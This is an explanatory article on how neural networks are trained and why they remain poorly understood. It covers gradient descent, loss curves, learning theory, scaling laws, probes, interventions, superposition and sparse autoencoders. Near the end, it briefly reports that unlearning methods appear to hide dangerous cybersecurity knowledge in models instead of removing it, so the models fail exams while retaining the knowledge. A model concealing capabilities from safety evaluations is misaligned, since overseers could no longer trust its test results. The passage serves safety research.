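# Why neural networks are poorly understood, and what analysing their training can show

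## What happens when a neural network is trained, and what can its builders see?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It combines an input, such as a photograph or the beginning of a sentence, with these parameters through a long series of simple operations. This produces an output, such as a label for the photograph or a probability for every word that might come next. Engineers choose the operations and their order, but a training program sets the parameters, starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them to improve the network's output on examples. The resulting network often works very well, but nobody can explain how the parameters of a large network produce most of what it does. Interpretability is the research field that tries to find out.

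People specify everything that goes into the process. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists an architecture (the operations), a dataset, a task with a measure of success, and a rule for updating the parameters. All of these can be specified in ordinary code. The outcome is hard to follow partly because of its size. The largest model described in *K2-Horizon* (Institute of Foundation Models, Abu Dhabi, 2026) has 379 billion parameters, and its main training phase updated them 450,000 times, using 15.1 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one).

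### One update, worked by hand

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong a network is on given data, and training adjusts the network to lower it. For a language model, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A token adds almost nothing to this average if the model confidently predicted it, but a lot if the model confidently predicted a different one.

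A model with one parameter is enough to show what an update does. Suppose the model multiplies its input by its parameter, *w*, and is trained on one example, with input 2 and correct output 6. The loss is the square of the error. If *w* starts at 1, the model outputs 2, the error is −4 and the loss is 16.

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when a parameter increases slightly. For this model, calculus gives 2 × error × input = 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means increasing *w* would lower the loss. Gradient descent therefore moves the parameter opposite to the gradient, by the gradient's size times a small constant called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, *w* rises by 0.8, to 1.8. The model now outputs 3.6 and the loss is 5.76.

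A real network goes through the same step with all its parameters at once:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here θ is the list of all parameters, *t* is the step number, η is the learning rate, and ∇*L*, the gradient of the loss, is now a list with one entry per parameter.

The gradient gives the slope only at the starting point. In the example, a slope of −16 over a movement of 0.8 predicts that the loss will fall by 12.8, but it fell by 10.24 because the slope flattened along the way, from −16 to −9.6. Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes along a direction. In the example it is 8 (a change of 6.4 over a distance of 0.8). Half the curvature times the square of the movement is 2.56, which is the whole difference between the predicted and actual falls.

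Curvature also limits how far a step can safely go. From the same starting point, with a loss of 16, different learning rates give these results:

| Learning rate | New value of *w* | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.8 | 5.76 |
| 0.125 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 5.0 | 16 |
| 0.30 | 5.8 | 31.36 |

At a learning rate of 0.25, which is 2 divided by the curvature, the step lands equally high on the other side of the valley. At any larger rate, each step lands higher than the last. A similar limit applies to neural networks. For plain gradient descent, *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) gives it as roughly 2 divided by the curvature in the sharpest direction.

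Finding that direction takes a lot of computation. Moving one parameter can change the gradient of another, so describing a network's curvature takes a square table, the Hessian matrix, with a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the table would have 49 billion billion entries. Some methods find only the largest curvature, without the full table, but they can need hundreds of rounds of calculation, and most studies have kept to networks of around 10 million parameters. Kalra and colleagues, most of them at Meta, instead take the update that training is about to make, stretch or shrink it until the loss just begins to rise, and calculate the curvature from the size of the resulting step. This usually takes only five or six evaluations of the loss, so they could follow curvature in public models of up to 7 billion parameters.

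### Minibatches and momentum

Computing the gradient over all the training data for every step would be far too slow, so training programs use a small sample, called a minibatch, and draw a new one for each update. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. A minibatch for the largest K2-Horizon model holds 33.5 million tokens, but that is only about one part in 450,000 of its training data.

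A minibatch gradient gives only roughly the right direction for an update, and sometimes the wrong one. The one-parameter model shows this if we add a second example, with input 1 and correct output 1. The first example fits best at *w* = 3 and the second at *w* = 1, and the average loss over both is lowest at *w* = 2.6, where it is 1.6. If a minibatch contains only the first example, its gradient at 2.6 is −3.2, so the update moves *w* up to 2.76. The update rule, working as designed, lowers the loss on the minibatch from 0.64 to 0.23 but raises the loss over the full training set from 1.6 to 1.664.

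To smooth out this noise, most training programs combine the latest gradient with earlier ones. With momentum, each update uses a running average of gradients in which older ones count for less. At the common setting of 0.9, the newest gradient has a weight of 10 per cent, the one before it 9 per cent, and the next 8.1 per cent. This averaging makes updates slower to respond when the gradient changes. Zhou, Liu and Lan (2019), in *Introducing LCA*, a post from the ride-hailing company Uber, point out that the gradients in such an average have a mean age of nine steps. If the slope under a parameter has reversed in the meantime, the parameter can keep moving in the old direction for a while. Adam, which is used to train most large language models, keeps a similar average and also scales each parameter's step according to how large its recent gradients have been.

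So a parameter can move in a direction that raises the loss because the minibatch was unrepresentative, momentum kept it moving, or the step was too long for the curvature. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) give the same causes in *LCA*, the research paper behind the Uber post. Their method, loss change allocation, divides each change in the loss among the individual parameters. Ordinary training software doesn't report such movements; it applies the update and draws the next minibatch.

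### What engineers watch

Builders usually watch training through the loss curve, a plot of the loss against the number of steps. It typically drops steeply and then flattens. *Manacá-1B* (2026), which describes a Portuguese language model with about a billion parameters, reports a training loss that falls from 11.41 to 2.48.

Engineers also measure the loss on text kept out of training. If this validation loss starts to rise while the training loss still falls, the model is fitting peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to new text. Manacá-1B's validation loss was still falling when training ended. It had reached 2.07, which corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among about eight next tokens.

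A third reading is the gradient's norm, a single number computed from all the gradient's entries that measures its size. In the Manacá run it stayed near 0.10 for most of training but jumped a handful of times, once to 24.5, and the training loss spiked briefly each time. Many programs scale down any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit. The norm is a poor early warning of loss spikes. In the largest K2-Horizon run, a raised norm was associated with a coming spike only in the last ten steps before it, and the K2 engineers suspect that the rise may already be part of the spike.

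When training goes wrong, engineers often return to a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of all the parameters at one moment of training. The K2 team saved one about every 250 steps. A monitoring program checked the recent loss every half hour and restarted the run from a checkpoint if the loss had stayed too high for ten steps in a row. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, but the loss kept spiking in almost the same place until the engineers went back to step 196,000. The problem then reappeared later in training, and the program restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rewind to an earlier checkpoint got training past it. Rewinding eventually worked, and the engineers did not need to know which parameters or data were at fault.

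Checkpoints also let engineers test a half-trained model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) reports that the developers of this Polish-led model did so at set intervals, and that a falling score typically pointed to a problem in the data and could seldom be reversed. Benchmarks can also reveal faults that are not obvious from the loss curve. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes a 3-billion-parameter model whose loss looked fine for the first trillion tokens. Its benchmark scores were rising too, and the engineers would have had little reason to suspect a fault without saved checkpoints of the company's previous model, which was little more than half the size but had scored higher at the same point in training. They traced the gap to a bug in how they had split the model's weights across two processors. Both parts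 started from the same random seed, so starting values that should have been independent were correlated. The engineers fixed the bug and restarted the run from the beginning.

### What one average leaves out

The loss still separates strong models from weak ones well, but it is less reliable for comparing models with similar losses. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plots benchmark performance against validation loss for models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data, and they all fall on a single curve. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters during training. Some had nearly the same loss but performed differently on reasoning tasks after further training, and in a few cases the model with the lower loss did worse.

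Even a perfect score for the whole network would not show what each part contributed. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network in which one part does all of the learning and another part is useless. Its loss curve could look the same as that of a network in which every part contributes. Suppose the loss falls from 1.85 to 1.84 in one step. Both halves of the network may have lowered it by 0.005, or one half may have lowered it by 0.05 while the other raised it by 0.04. Anyone who sees only the total can't tell which happened, yet in the second case an engineer might want to keep the half that raised the loss from changing.

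The loss is also an average over examples, so if a model suddenly learns something that matters for one token in ten thousand, the curve will barely bend. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a smooth overall loss can therefore hide abrupt changes in individual abilities.

Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can record every parameter, gradient and intermediate value in a network, a freedom that few sciences have, and they see the obstacle as complexity rather than opacity. Storage does limit what can be kept at the largest scale. One copy of the biggest K2-Horizon model takes 758 gigabytes, so a copy after each of its 450,000 steps would fill roughly 340 petabytes, and the team deleted most checkpoints as it went. With every copy, a researcher could look up any parameter at any step, see that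 it rose by a tiny amount, and reconstruct the gradients that moved it. They would still not know what the parameter does in the network, or whether the change had anything to do with the model's learning to add numbers or close a bracket. Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, describes gradient descent as a search that finds a solution without providing an explanation.

According to Barez and colleagues, most interpretability work studies the finished model as a fixed object. If a model gives a false answer, researchers look for the internal components that produced it, perhaps by altering some of them and running the model again. Researchers can instead study training dynamics, meaning how the model's parameters and behaviour change during training. They would then look for the checkpoint at which the false answer first appeared, and for the examples or parameter changes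 that pushed the model towards it.

In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue for the second approach. They regard a model as a snapshot of a process, and think it is more scientific to ask why a model developed a behaviour than why it gave a certain output. They say an account of the process could apply to any model the process produces, whereas an account of one finished model covers one set of parameters. So far this is more a hope than a result, and findings about one finished model sometimes do hold in others. Studying training also requires more material. Many developers publish the parameters of their finished models, but a training history needs checkpoints, logs and preferably the data in the order used in training. The K2 team, which released 380 checkpoints for its six models, notes that other developers rarely release such records with their public models.

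## Why are networks that people build still poorly understood?

People build neural networks without deciding what any of the parameters will do. By contrast, an engineer who designs a bridge chooses every beam and calculates the load it will carry, and a programmer who writes payroll software decides which lines compute the tax. If the bridge sags or the tax comes out wrong, somebody can look up what the faulty part was for. The builders of a neural network can't do this when it makes a mistake.

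People who build a neural network specify its architecture, dataset, objective and learning rule. The architecture defines an enormous family of possible functions, one for every setting of the parameters. Optimisation uses the learning rule to search this family, repeatedly lowering the loss to find a function that does well on the data. But the loss depends only on the network's outputs, so two networks with the same outputs have the same loss, even if one recognises birds with separate detectors for beaks, wings and feathers and the other uses thousands of overlapping numerical patterns. Nothing in the basic training rule favours the network with separate detectors. Recognisable parts sometimes form anyway, but nobody designed them, and finding them takes a research project of its own.

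In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts language models with ordinary software. A video-game character speaks a line of dialogue because a person programmed it to, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can explain precisely why it produced one word rather than another. Amodei calls this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Simon and colleagues see more precedent, since steam engines came before thermodynamics, and early aeroplanes, built largely by trial and error, helped to motivate aerodynamic theory. These precedents are only partial, because the builder of an early steam engine could explain what each valve was for.

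Networks are hard to understand partly because of what they have to learn. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights, and most of the information in them came from the data. Some tasks have a short solution. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Writers of Go manuals have long tried to reduce that game to rules too, largely without success.

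Lillicrap and Kording think everyday knowledge is more like Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no short principle generates such facts. When they wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs to classify, below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand the compressed versions either.

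### Five questions behind one word

People who disagree about whether anyone understands neural networks often have different questions in mind. In 2026 these questions have quite different answers.

| Question | State of knowledge in 2026 |
|---|---|
| What operations does the network carry out, and how does training change it? | Complete, at least for the people who built it |
| How well will it perform on average? | Good forecasts of the loss, based on measurements of smaller models |
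| Which skills will it acquire, and when? | Exact answers for some simplified networks; for large models, mostly testing |
| Why does it do well on examples it has never seen? | Exact answers for special cases, no general explanation |
| What internal mechanism produces a given output? | Partial accounts of a small share of behaviours |

Some people think the complete answer in the first row settles the matter. Sean Trott, who studies how language models handle word meanings, writes in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* about a reviewer who criticised one of his manuscripts. The reviewer argued that researchers already know, more or less, how these models work, so there was no need to look for the mechanisms. The other reviewers disagreed.

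Researchers can know every step of a network's calculation and still be unable to explain what the steps do together. The objection is right that no equation or hidden force is left to discover, since anyone with the parameters can compute any output. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks in which a researcher knows every connection, the activity of every neuron, the learning rule and the whole training history, and asks what understanding would still require. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. Even with all that information, researchers could not say how it does so, except by pointing to its weights and elementary operations. Gyges similarly accepts that a language model is "just statistics", but compares this to saying that rivers are just water, which is true but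 tells you almost nothing about any particular river.

Simon and colleagues argue that networks are hard to understand because architecture, data and learning rule interact through a very large number of parameters, each of which affects how the others change. This mutual influence can be seen with only two parameters.

### A learning process that theorists have solved

*Neural networks* (2023) describes an exact solution of the learning process, for networks of any depth and data of any structure, as a gold standard for understanding deep learning. Nobody has a solution that general. The best-known partial success concerns deep linear networks. Each layer of an ordinary network multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a nonlinear operation, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. A deep linear network leaves out the nonlinear operation, which makes its layers equivalent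 to a single multiplication. It can therefore compute only what a one-layer network can, although it learns very differently from one.

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked out the whole course of training for such a network. They later used the solution in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) to study how children acquire categories. In one example there, the network is given one of four items (canary, salmon, oak or rose) and must output its properties, such as being able to move, fly or swim.

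A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the associations between items and properties into independent patterns called modes. One mode separates animals from plants, and others separate birds from fish and trees from flowers. Each mode has a strength, *s*, which reflects how much of the data it accounts for. The animal–plant mode is stronger than the modes for finer distinctions.

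With one hidden layer between input and output, the network handles each mode through two weights: *p*, leading into the hidden layer, and *q*, leading out of it. Their product, *a* = *pq*, is how much of the mode the network has learned so far, and training raises it towards *s*. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at these rates:

$$\tau\frac{dp}{dt} = q\,(s-a), \qquad \tau\frac{dq}{dt} = p\,(s-a)$$

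Here *t* is time and τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate; halving the rate doubles τ. The remaining error, *s* − *a*, drives both weights, but the speed of each also depends on the size of the other. When both are near zero they hardly move, even though the error is at its largest. As they grow they speed each other up, until the shrinking error slows them down again. If the two weights start out equal, their product obeys

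$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s-a)$$

and a mode that starts at size *a*₀ reaches half its strength at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)$$

With *a*₀ = 0.01, a mode of strength 4 takes about 0.75τ to get halfway, and a mode of strength 1 takes about 2.3τ. The table shows the progress of both, alongside a network with a single layer of weights that starts from zero.

| Time | Two layers, *s* = 4 | Two layers, *s* = 1 | One layer, any *s* |
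|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5τ | 12% learned | 3% | 39% |
| 1τ | 88% | 7% | 63% |
| 2τ | over 99% | 36% | 86% |
| 3τ | over 99% | 80% | 95% |
| 4τ | over 99% | 97% | 98% |

If the animal–plant mode had strength 4 and the bird–fish mode strength 1, the two-layer network would first learn to tell animals from plants, seem to stall for a while, and then learn to tell birds from fish. The single-layer network makes the same proportional progress on every mode, so the stages in the two-layer network come from its depth.

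The solution gives the order in which the network learns skills and how long each one takes, and it explains the delays. It assumes uncorrelated inputs, tiny training steps, and starting weights that are either very small or specially aligned. In simulations, linear networks that started from small random weights closely followed the solution. So did a nonlinear network trained on the same task, which had 32 items with 1,000 features each. Saxe and colleagues warned that the nonlinear network's agreement with the solution probably depends on the task.

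A linear network also cannot learn, for example, that a feature matters only when another one is present, so it would do badly on most practical problems. Theorists are still extending the approach, and *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) uses linear modules to analyse networks that include a nonlinear operation. The formula also needs the strength of every mode in advance, which is a harder limit. Four animals and plants are easy to tabulate, but nobody has a comparable table for the contents of the internet.

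Even this solution does not assign specific roles to individual neurons. If you multiply the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix and the second layer's by its inverse, the outputs stay the same. Saxe and colleagues found that when training starts from small random weights, the hidden layer's arrangement is fixed only up to an arbitrary rotation. The distinction between animals and plants will therefore usually be spread over many neurons, in a different mixture each time someone trains the network. Someone inspecting the neurons one by one could easily miss it, even if the network had learned it perfectly. Fewer such changes leave a nonlinear network's outputs the same, but Amodei reports that most single neurons in Anthropic's early language models also responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts.

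### Very wide networks

Deep linear networks simplify the way the output depends on the input. Another approach simplifies the way it depends on the parameters. If training moves the parameters only slightly from their starting values, θ₀, the output changes almost in proportion to the movement, and a linear approximation can stand in for the network:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

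The approximation can still be a complicated function of the input *x*. How it learns depends on the neural tangent kernel, which compares the gradients of the output for two inputs:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$$

The kernel measures how much training on one example shifts the output on another. In the one-parameter model from the previous section, the output is *w* times the input, so the gradient of the output is the input, and the kernel for two inputs is their product. The first update, on input 2, raised *w* by 0.8. This raised the output for input 1 by 0.8 and for input 3 by 2.4, in proportion to their kernel values with input 2, which are 2 and 6.

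The linear approximation becomes exact as a network's layers grow infinitely wide, given a common choice of starting weights. Each weight barely changes during training, but there are so many weights that together they change the output substantially. For small steps and a squared-error loss, theorists can then calculate the function that training will produce and its expected error on new examples. Simon and colleagues describe these predictions as accurate for such networks but unrealistic for ordinary ones in an important respect. In an infinitely wide network, the hidden layers respond to an input at the end of training almost exactly as they did at the random start, so the network never forms new internal features. Theorists call such training "lazy", and a theory of lazy networks often overestimates how much data a real network needs.

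In "rich" training, the hidden features adapt to the data. Theorists produce it in very wide networks by making the final layer's contribution even smaller, so that the weights must move further to produce the same output. Changing the scale of the output can also switch a network of ordinary size between the two regimes. Simon and colleagues show this with a network of 200 hidden neurons that learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied its output by 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three target neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell but the weights barely moved, so a falling loss doesn't prove that a network has formed new features.

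Some recent evidence suggests that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model, is close to lazy training. Theorists have solved a growing number of special cases of rich training, such as networks with one hidden layer and artificial data, but have no common framework for these cases.

### Forecasts from smaller models

Engineers planning a large training run rely mostly on regularities that researchers measured before anyone could derive them. The most important are scaling laws. Within one family of architectures, the final loss on new data falls as a power of the amount of computation, the amount of data or the number of parameters, provided the other two are not limiting performance. If the exponent for computation were 0.1, each tenfold increase in computation would lower the loss by about 21 per cent. A team can fit such a curve to small models and use it to estimate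 the loss of a much larger one.

Nobody knows why the curve has this shape or what sets the exponent. Proposed explanations appeal to the structure of the data, to the way networks pack features together, and to the architecture and optimiser. Simon and colleagues propose a demanding test for any of them: calculate the exponent before training the models. No theory can yet do this reliably in realistic settings, though they see recent progress. The law also forecasts a single average, with all the blind spots of the loss curve. (The tendency of curvature to settle near the stability limit, known as the edge of stability, is another regularity that theory explains only in part.)

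Theory has done more to help with hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate and minibatch size. A good learning rate for a narrow network is usually too high for a wide one, and searching for the right one on the largest model would be too expensive. Theorists studied the limit of infinite width and found how to change the starting weights and learning rates as a network gets wider so that its features keep adapting at a steady pace. This method is called the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. In tests on language models of several widths, the best learning rate dropped as width increased under the usual method but stayed nearly constant under μP. Engineers can therefore tune a small model and use the same learning rate for a large one.

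This works better than the theory can explain. The derivation applies to infinitely wide networks, and real models are far from that, so success depends on the best settings levelling off quickly as width grows. Some studies suggest that a few summary statistics of the network level off early and largely determine the best settings. Scaling depth is less settled. Two ways of scaling very deep networks lead to different solutions, and theorists do not yet know which is more important to study. The rules for changing minibatch size are simpler. With plain SGD, doubling both the minibatch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps leaves the course of training nearly unchanged. For Adam and similar methods, theory suggests raising the learning rate only in proportion to the square root of the minibatch size.

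### Skills and generalisation

Developers train language models to predict text, and the models gain other abilities as by-products. A team that can forecast a model's loss to two decimal places may still be unable to predict whether the model will write good poems. Trott asks readers to imagine a machine of cogs and levers that its builders train to emit certain patterns of exhaust fumes, and that also learns to drive. The builders have plausible guesses about why it learned to drive, but they could not have predicted that it would.

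Researchers can sometimes reason from the training objective to what a model is likely to learn. Gyges gives the example of a written argument between Alice and Bob. A model that predicts it well must keep track of who holds which views, so training should favour some way of representing individual people. This reasoning makes some abilities less surprising in hindsight, but researchers can't use it to tell how large a model has to be, at which training step the ability will appear, or whether the model will use a cruder method instead.

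Researchers also don't fully understand why neural networks generalise, meaning that they perform well on examples outside the training data. A large network could fit its training examples in countless ways, most of which would be useless on new examples. Older theories of learning guaranteed good results by restricting the functions a method could choose from, but neural networks generalise better than those theories can guarantee.

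The usual explanation is that training has a built-in bias towards simple functions. The deep linear network shows one version of this bias, since it learns strong patterns first and weak ones, which are more likely to be noise, later. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a more dramatic case called grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples, makes no apparent progress for a long time, and then abruptly starts to succeed on new ones. Measures of the network's internal complexity typically fall as this happens, as if it had replaced a long list of memorised examples with a compact method.

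But nobody has found a definition of simplicity that works for networks in general. Simon and colleagues list several candidates, including the size of the weights and the length of the shortest program that would compute the function, and leave the question open. Even a working definition would not be enough without an account of the data, because no single learning method can generalise on completely arbitrary data. Real images and texts share regularities, such as patterns nested inside larger patterns, and a full explanation would have to include which of these a network uses.

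Mechanistic interpretability studies the mechanism behind a given output, the last row of the table. Simon and colleagues call it still largely qualitative, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes many intriguing results but little agreement on an overarching framework.

### Is a complete theory possible?

Simon and colleagues believe these pieces will develop into a theory, which they call learning mechanics, after mechanics in physics. It would start from the equations of training and make quantitative predictions that experiments could refute. Like a theory of gases, it would mostly describe coarse quantities, such as the loss or the overall pattern of features, rather than individual parameters. They expect mechanistic interpretability to work alongside it, as biology does alongside physics.

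They also answer the common complaint that competent people have tried for decades and failed. They give three replies: successful deep learning is fairly recent, many of the regularities worth explaining only appeared as models grew, and sciences have often needed decades. These are fair reasons not to give up, but they aren't evidence that a theory is close. They largely agree with another common objection, that large language models are far more complex than the simple systems theorists can handle. In the near term, they hope for local theories of individual pieces, and μP shows that such a theory can save money long before anyone has a theory of the whole model.

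Some people expect AI systems to work out the theory before humans do. Simon and colleagues think people working with AI are more likely to work it out first, and argue that human oversight will need a theory people can follow, whoever develops it.

Neural networks may also have no short explanation. Gyges suggests that in a perfectly optimised system, with nothing wasted, the only correct explanation of what it does would be the entire system. In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Dean Ball draws on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that for some systems, even someone who knows all the rules can predict the behaviour only by running them. Ball suspects that neural networks will never be fully explainable, and that making them understandable might make them less capable.

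No one has shown that trained networks are irreducible in this sense, and scaling laws already provide a shortcut for predicting one quantity. Ball himself expects engineers to make the models fairly predictable.

Lillicrap and Kording make the doubt more precise by contrasting brains with gases. Temperature and pressure can summarise a gas because its atoms are interchangeable. Each cell in a brain may be unique and shaped by its whole history, in which case no short summary could reproduce what the brain does. The same worry applies to trained networks. Simon and colleagues can point to signs of order across networks: image generators with different architectures produce almost identical pictures when given the same random input, and the internal representations of large models seem to grow more alike as the models improve, though how alike they look depends heavily on the measure of similarity.

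These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a theory could predict loss curves, good settings and the broad order of learning without giving a compact account of how one network recognises a balloon. Lillicrap and Kording similarly recommend focusing on architectures and learning rules, which they think are more useful to know than a finished set of weights for someone who wants to change the system.

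### "Grown, not made"

People often summarise this by saying that neural networks are grown rather than made. Amodei credits a version of the saying to his co-founder Chris Olah and explains it. A gardener chooses the species, provides water and light, and puts up a trellis, but doesn't decide where each leaf grows. Similarly, developers choose an architecture, data and an algorithm, but the mechanisms inside the model form during training.

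Comparing training to growing a plant can mislead. Engineers wrote every operation in a network and can read and alter every number in it, whereas no gardener wrote a plant's chemistry. Engineers can also resume training from an earlier checkpoint with different data. The word "grown" may also suggest that the process can't be explained, but it can be for at least one simple case, the deep linear network.

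Trott has used the metaphor himself but has mixed feelings about it. He likes how quickly it conveys that people can create something without fully controlling or understanding it. It also makes the human role clear, because people grow plants for food, whereas nobody made dark matter, which is also poorly understood. But the metaphor leaves out what the engineers do not understand, and why. In his own description, engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but they do not always know why it ends up doing other things, or how it does them.

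## What have companies and universities learned by examining finished models?

A finished model is easier to study than a model in training because it stays the same from one experiment to the next. Experiments on finished models have explained some individual outputs in detail and produced a few tools that companies use in products, but researchers still disagree about which parts of a network are worth examining.

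Nearly all large language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer maintains a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Layers contain attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time and contains the neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to it:

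$$h \leftarrow h + a_i\,w_i$$

Here *h* is the residual stream, *a*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that neuron's fixed vector. The neuron can add more or less of its vector, or subtract it, but it can't add a different one.

Researchers use "feature" to mean a property that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and "circuit" to mean a group of connected parts that carry out a task together.

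### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one for harmful requests, researchers collect requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, run the model on each, and record the activations at one layer. They then train the probe to recover the labels, leaving the model itself unchanged. Most probes are just a weighted sum converted into a probability:

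$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training sets the weights *v* and the constant *b*. If *h* were two numbers, (2, −1), with weights (1.5, 0.5) and a constant of −1, the sum would be 1.5 and the probability 0.82. A real *h* has thousands of entries, but the calculation still takes little enough compute to run on every request. Anthropic uses probes to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user, as Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*.

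In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even in kinds of prompts that were not in their training data. But before training a probe, someone has to think of the concept and find labelled examples of it. The probe may also learn an incidental feature of those examples, so if the harmful requests all happen to be long, it may detect length rather than harmful intent.

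An accurate probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. For example, a model may represent at some layer which language an arithmetic question is written in, but not use that information to calculate the answer.

### Causal interventions

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change that information inside the model and see what happens to the output. They can set a neuron's activation to zero (ablation), add a vector that represents a concept to the model's activations (steering), or copy activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another.

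Suppose someone asks a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. If researchers replace the model's internal representation of a spider with that of an ant, and the answer changes from eight to six, then the model was using that representation to work out the answer. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used this kind of spider-to-ant swap in July 2026. A probe might have detected the spider representation, but it could not have shown that the answer depended on it.

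A failed intervention is harder to interpret. If two neurons both supply a fact, switching off either one alone may change nothing. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Large changes can mislead in the opposite way, by pushing the model into a state it never reaches in normal use, where almost any output may break.

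Interventions have already corrected some impressions that came from testing models' outputs. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, then check that it fails an exam on the subject. But a model can fail the exam even if the knowledge is still there. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had been trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

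### Superposition

Researchers originally hoped to understand networks one neuron at a time. They met an early obstacle in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, where one neuron fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models seemed even harder to understand this way. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 Anthropic paper by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things.

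The leading explanation was the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network with more features to represent than neurons represents each feature as a pattern across many neurons. Each pattern is a direction, and the directions overlap. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a post for lay readers, illustrates this with five concepts in two neurons. If the two neurons' activations are the coordinates of a point on a page, the five concepts can be arrows spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle.

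The network can read a concept by measuring how far the point lies along that concept's arrow. When only "dog" is active, with strength 1, the reading is 1 for "dog", 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two concepts. A rule that ignores readings below 0.5 correctly reports only "dog". But if "dog" and "heart" are both active with strength 1, and the arrow for "apple" lies between theirs, the reading is 0.62 for "apple" and only 0.19 each for "dog" and "heart". The rule then wrongly reports "apple" and misses the two concepts that are active.

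A network can tolerate such errors if the concepts rarely occur together, and most concepts rarely do. A network with thousands of neurons can also fit a great many nearly perpendicular directions, so any two interfere much less than in the example.

*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that people often confuse the two ideas. Polysemanticity is an observation about what makes neurons fire, and superposition is one possible cause of it. A network with exactly as many features as neurons could still mix the features in every neuron, as the deep linear network does when training leaves its hidden layer in an arbitrary rotation.

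### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the cause, researchers need to recover the directions before they can interpret anything. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train on the first one's activations. It turns the activations *h* into a much longer list of features *f*, and then tries to rebuild *h* from that list:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

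ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the basic version, training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of the features:

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j$$

The penalty pushes most entries of *f* to zero, so each input has to be represented by a few active features. Researchers then collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describe what those texts have in common, or get a language model to describe it.

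Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a model with one layer and 512 neurons and extracted more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In 2024 Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. Researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they held it at a high value, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

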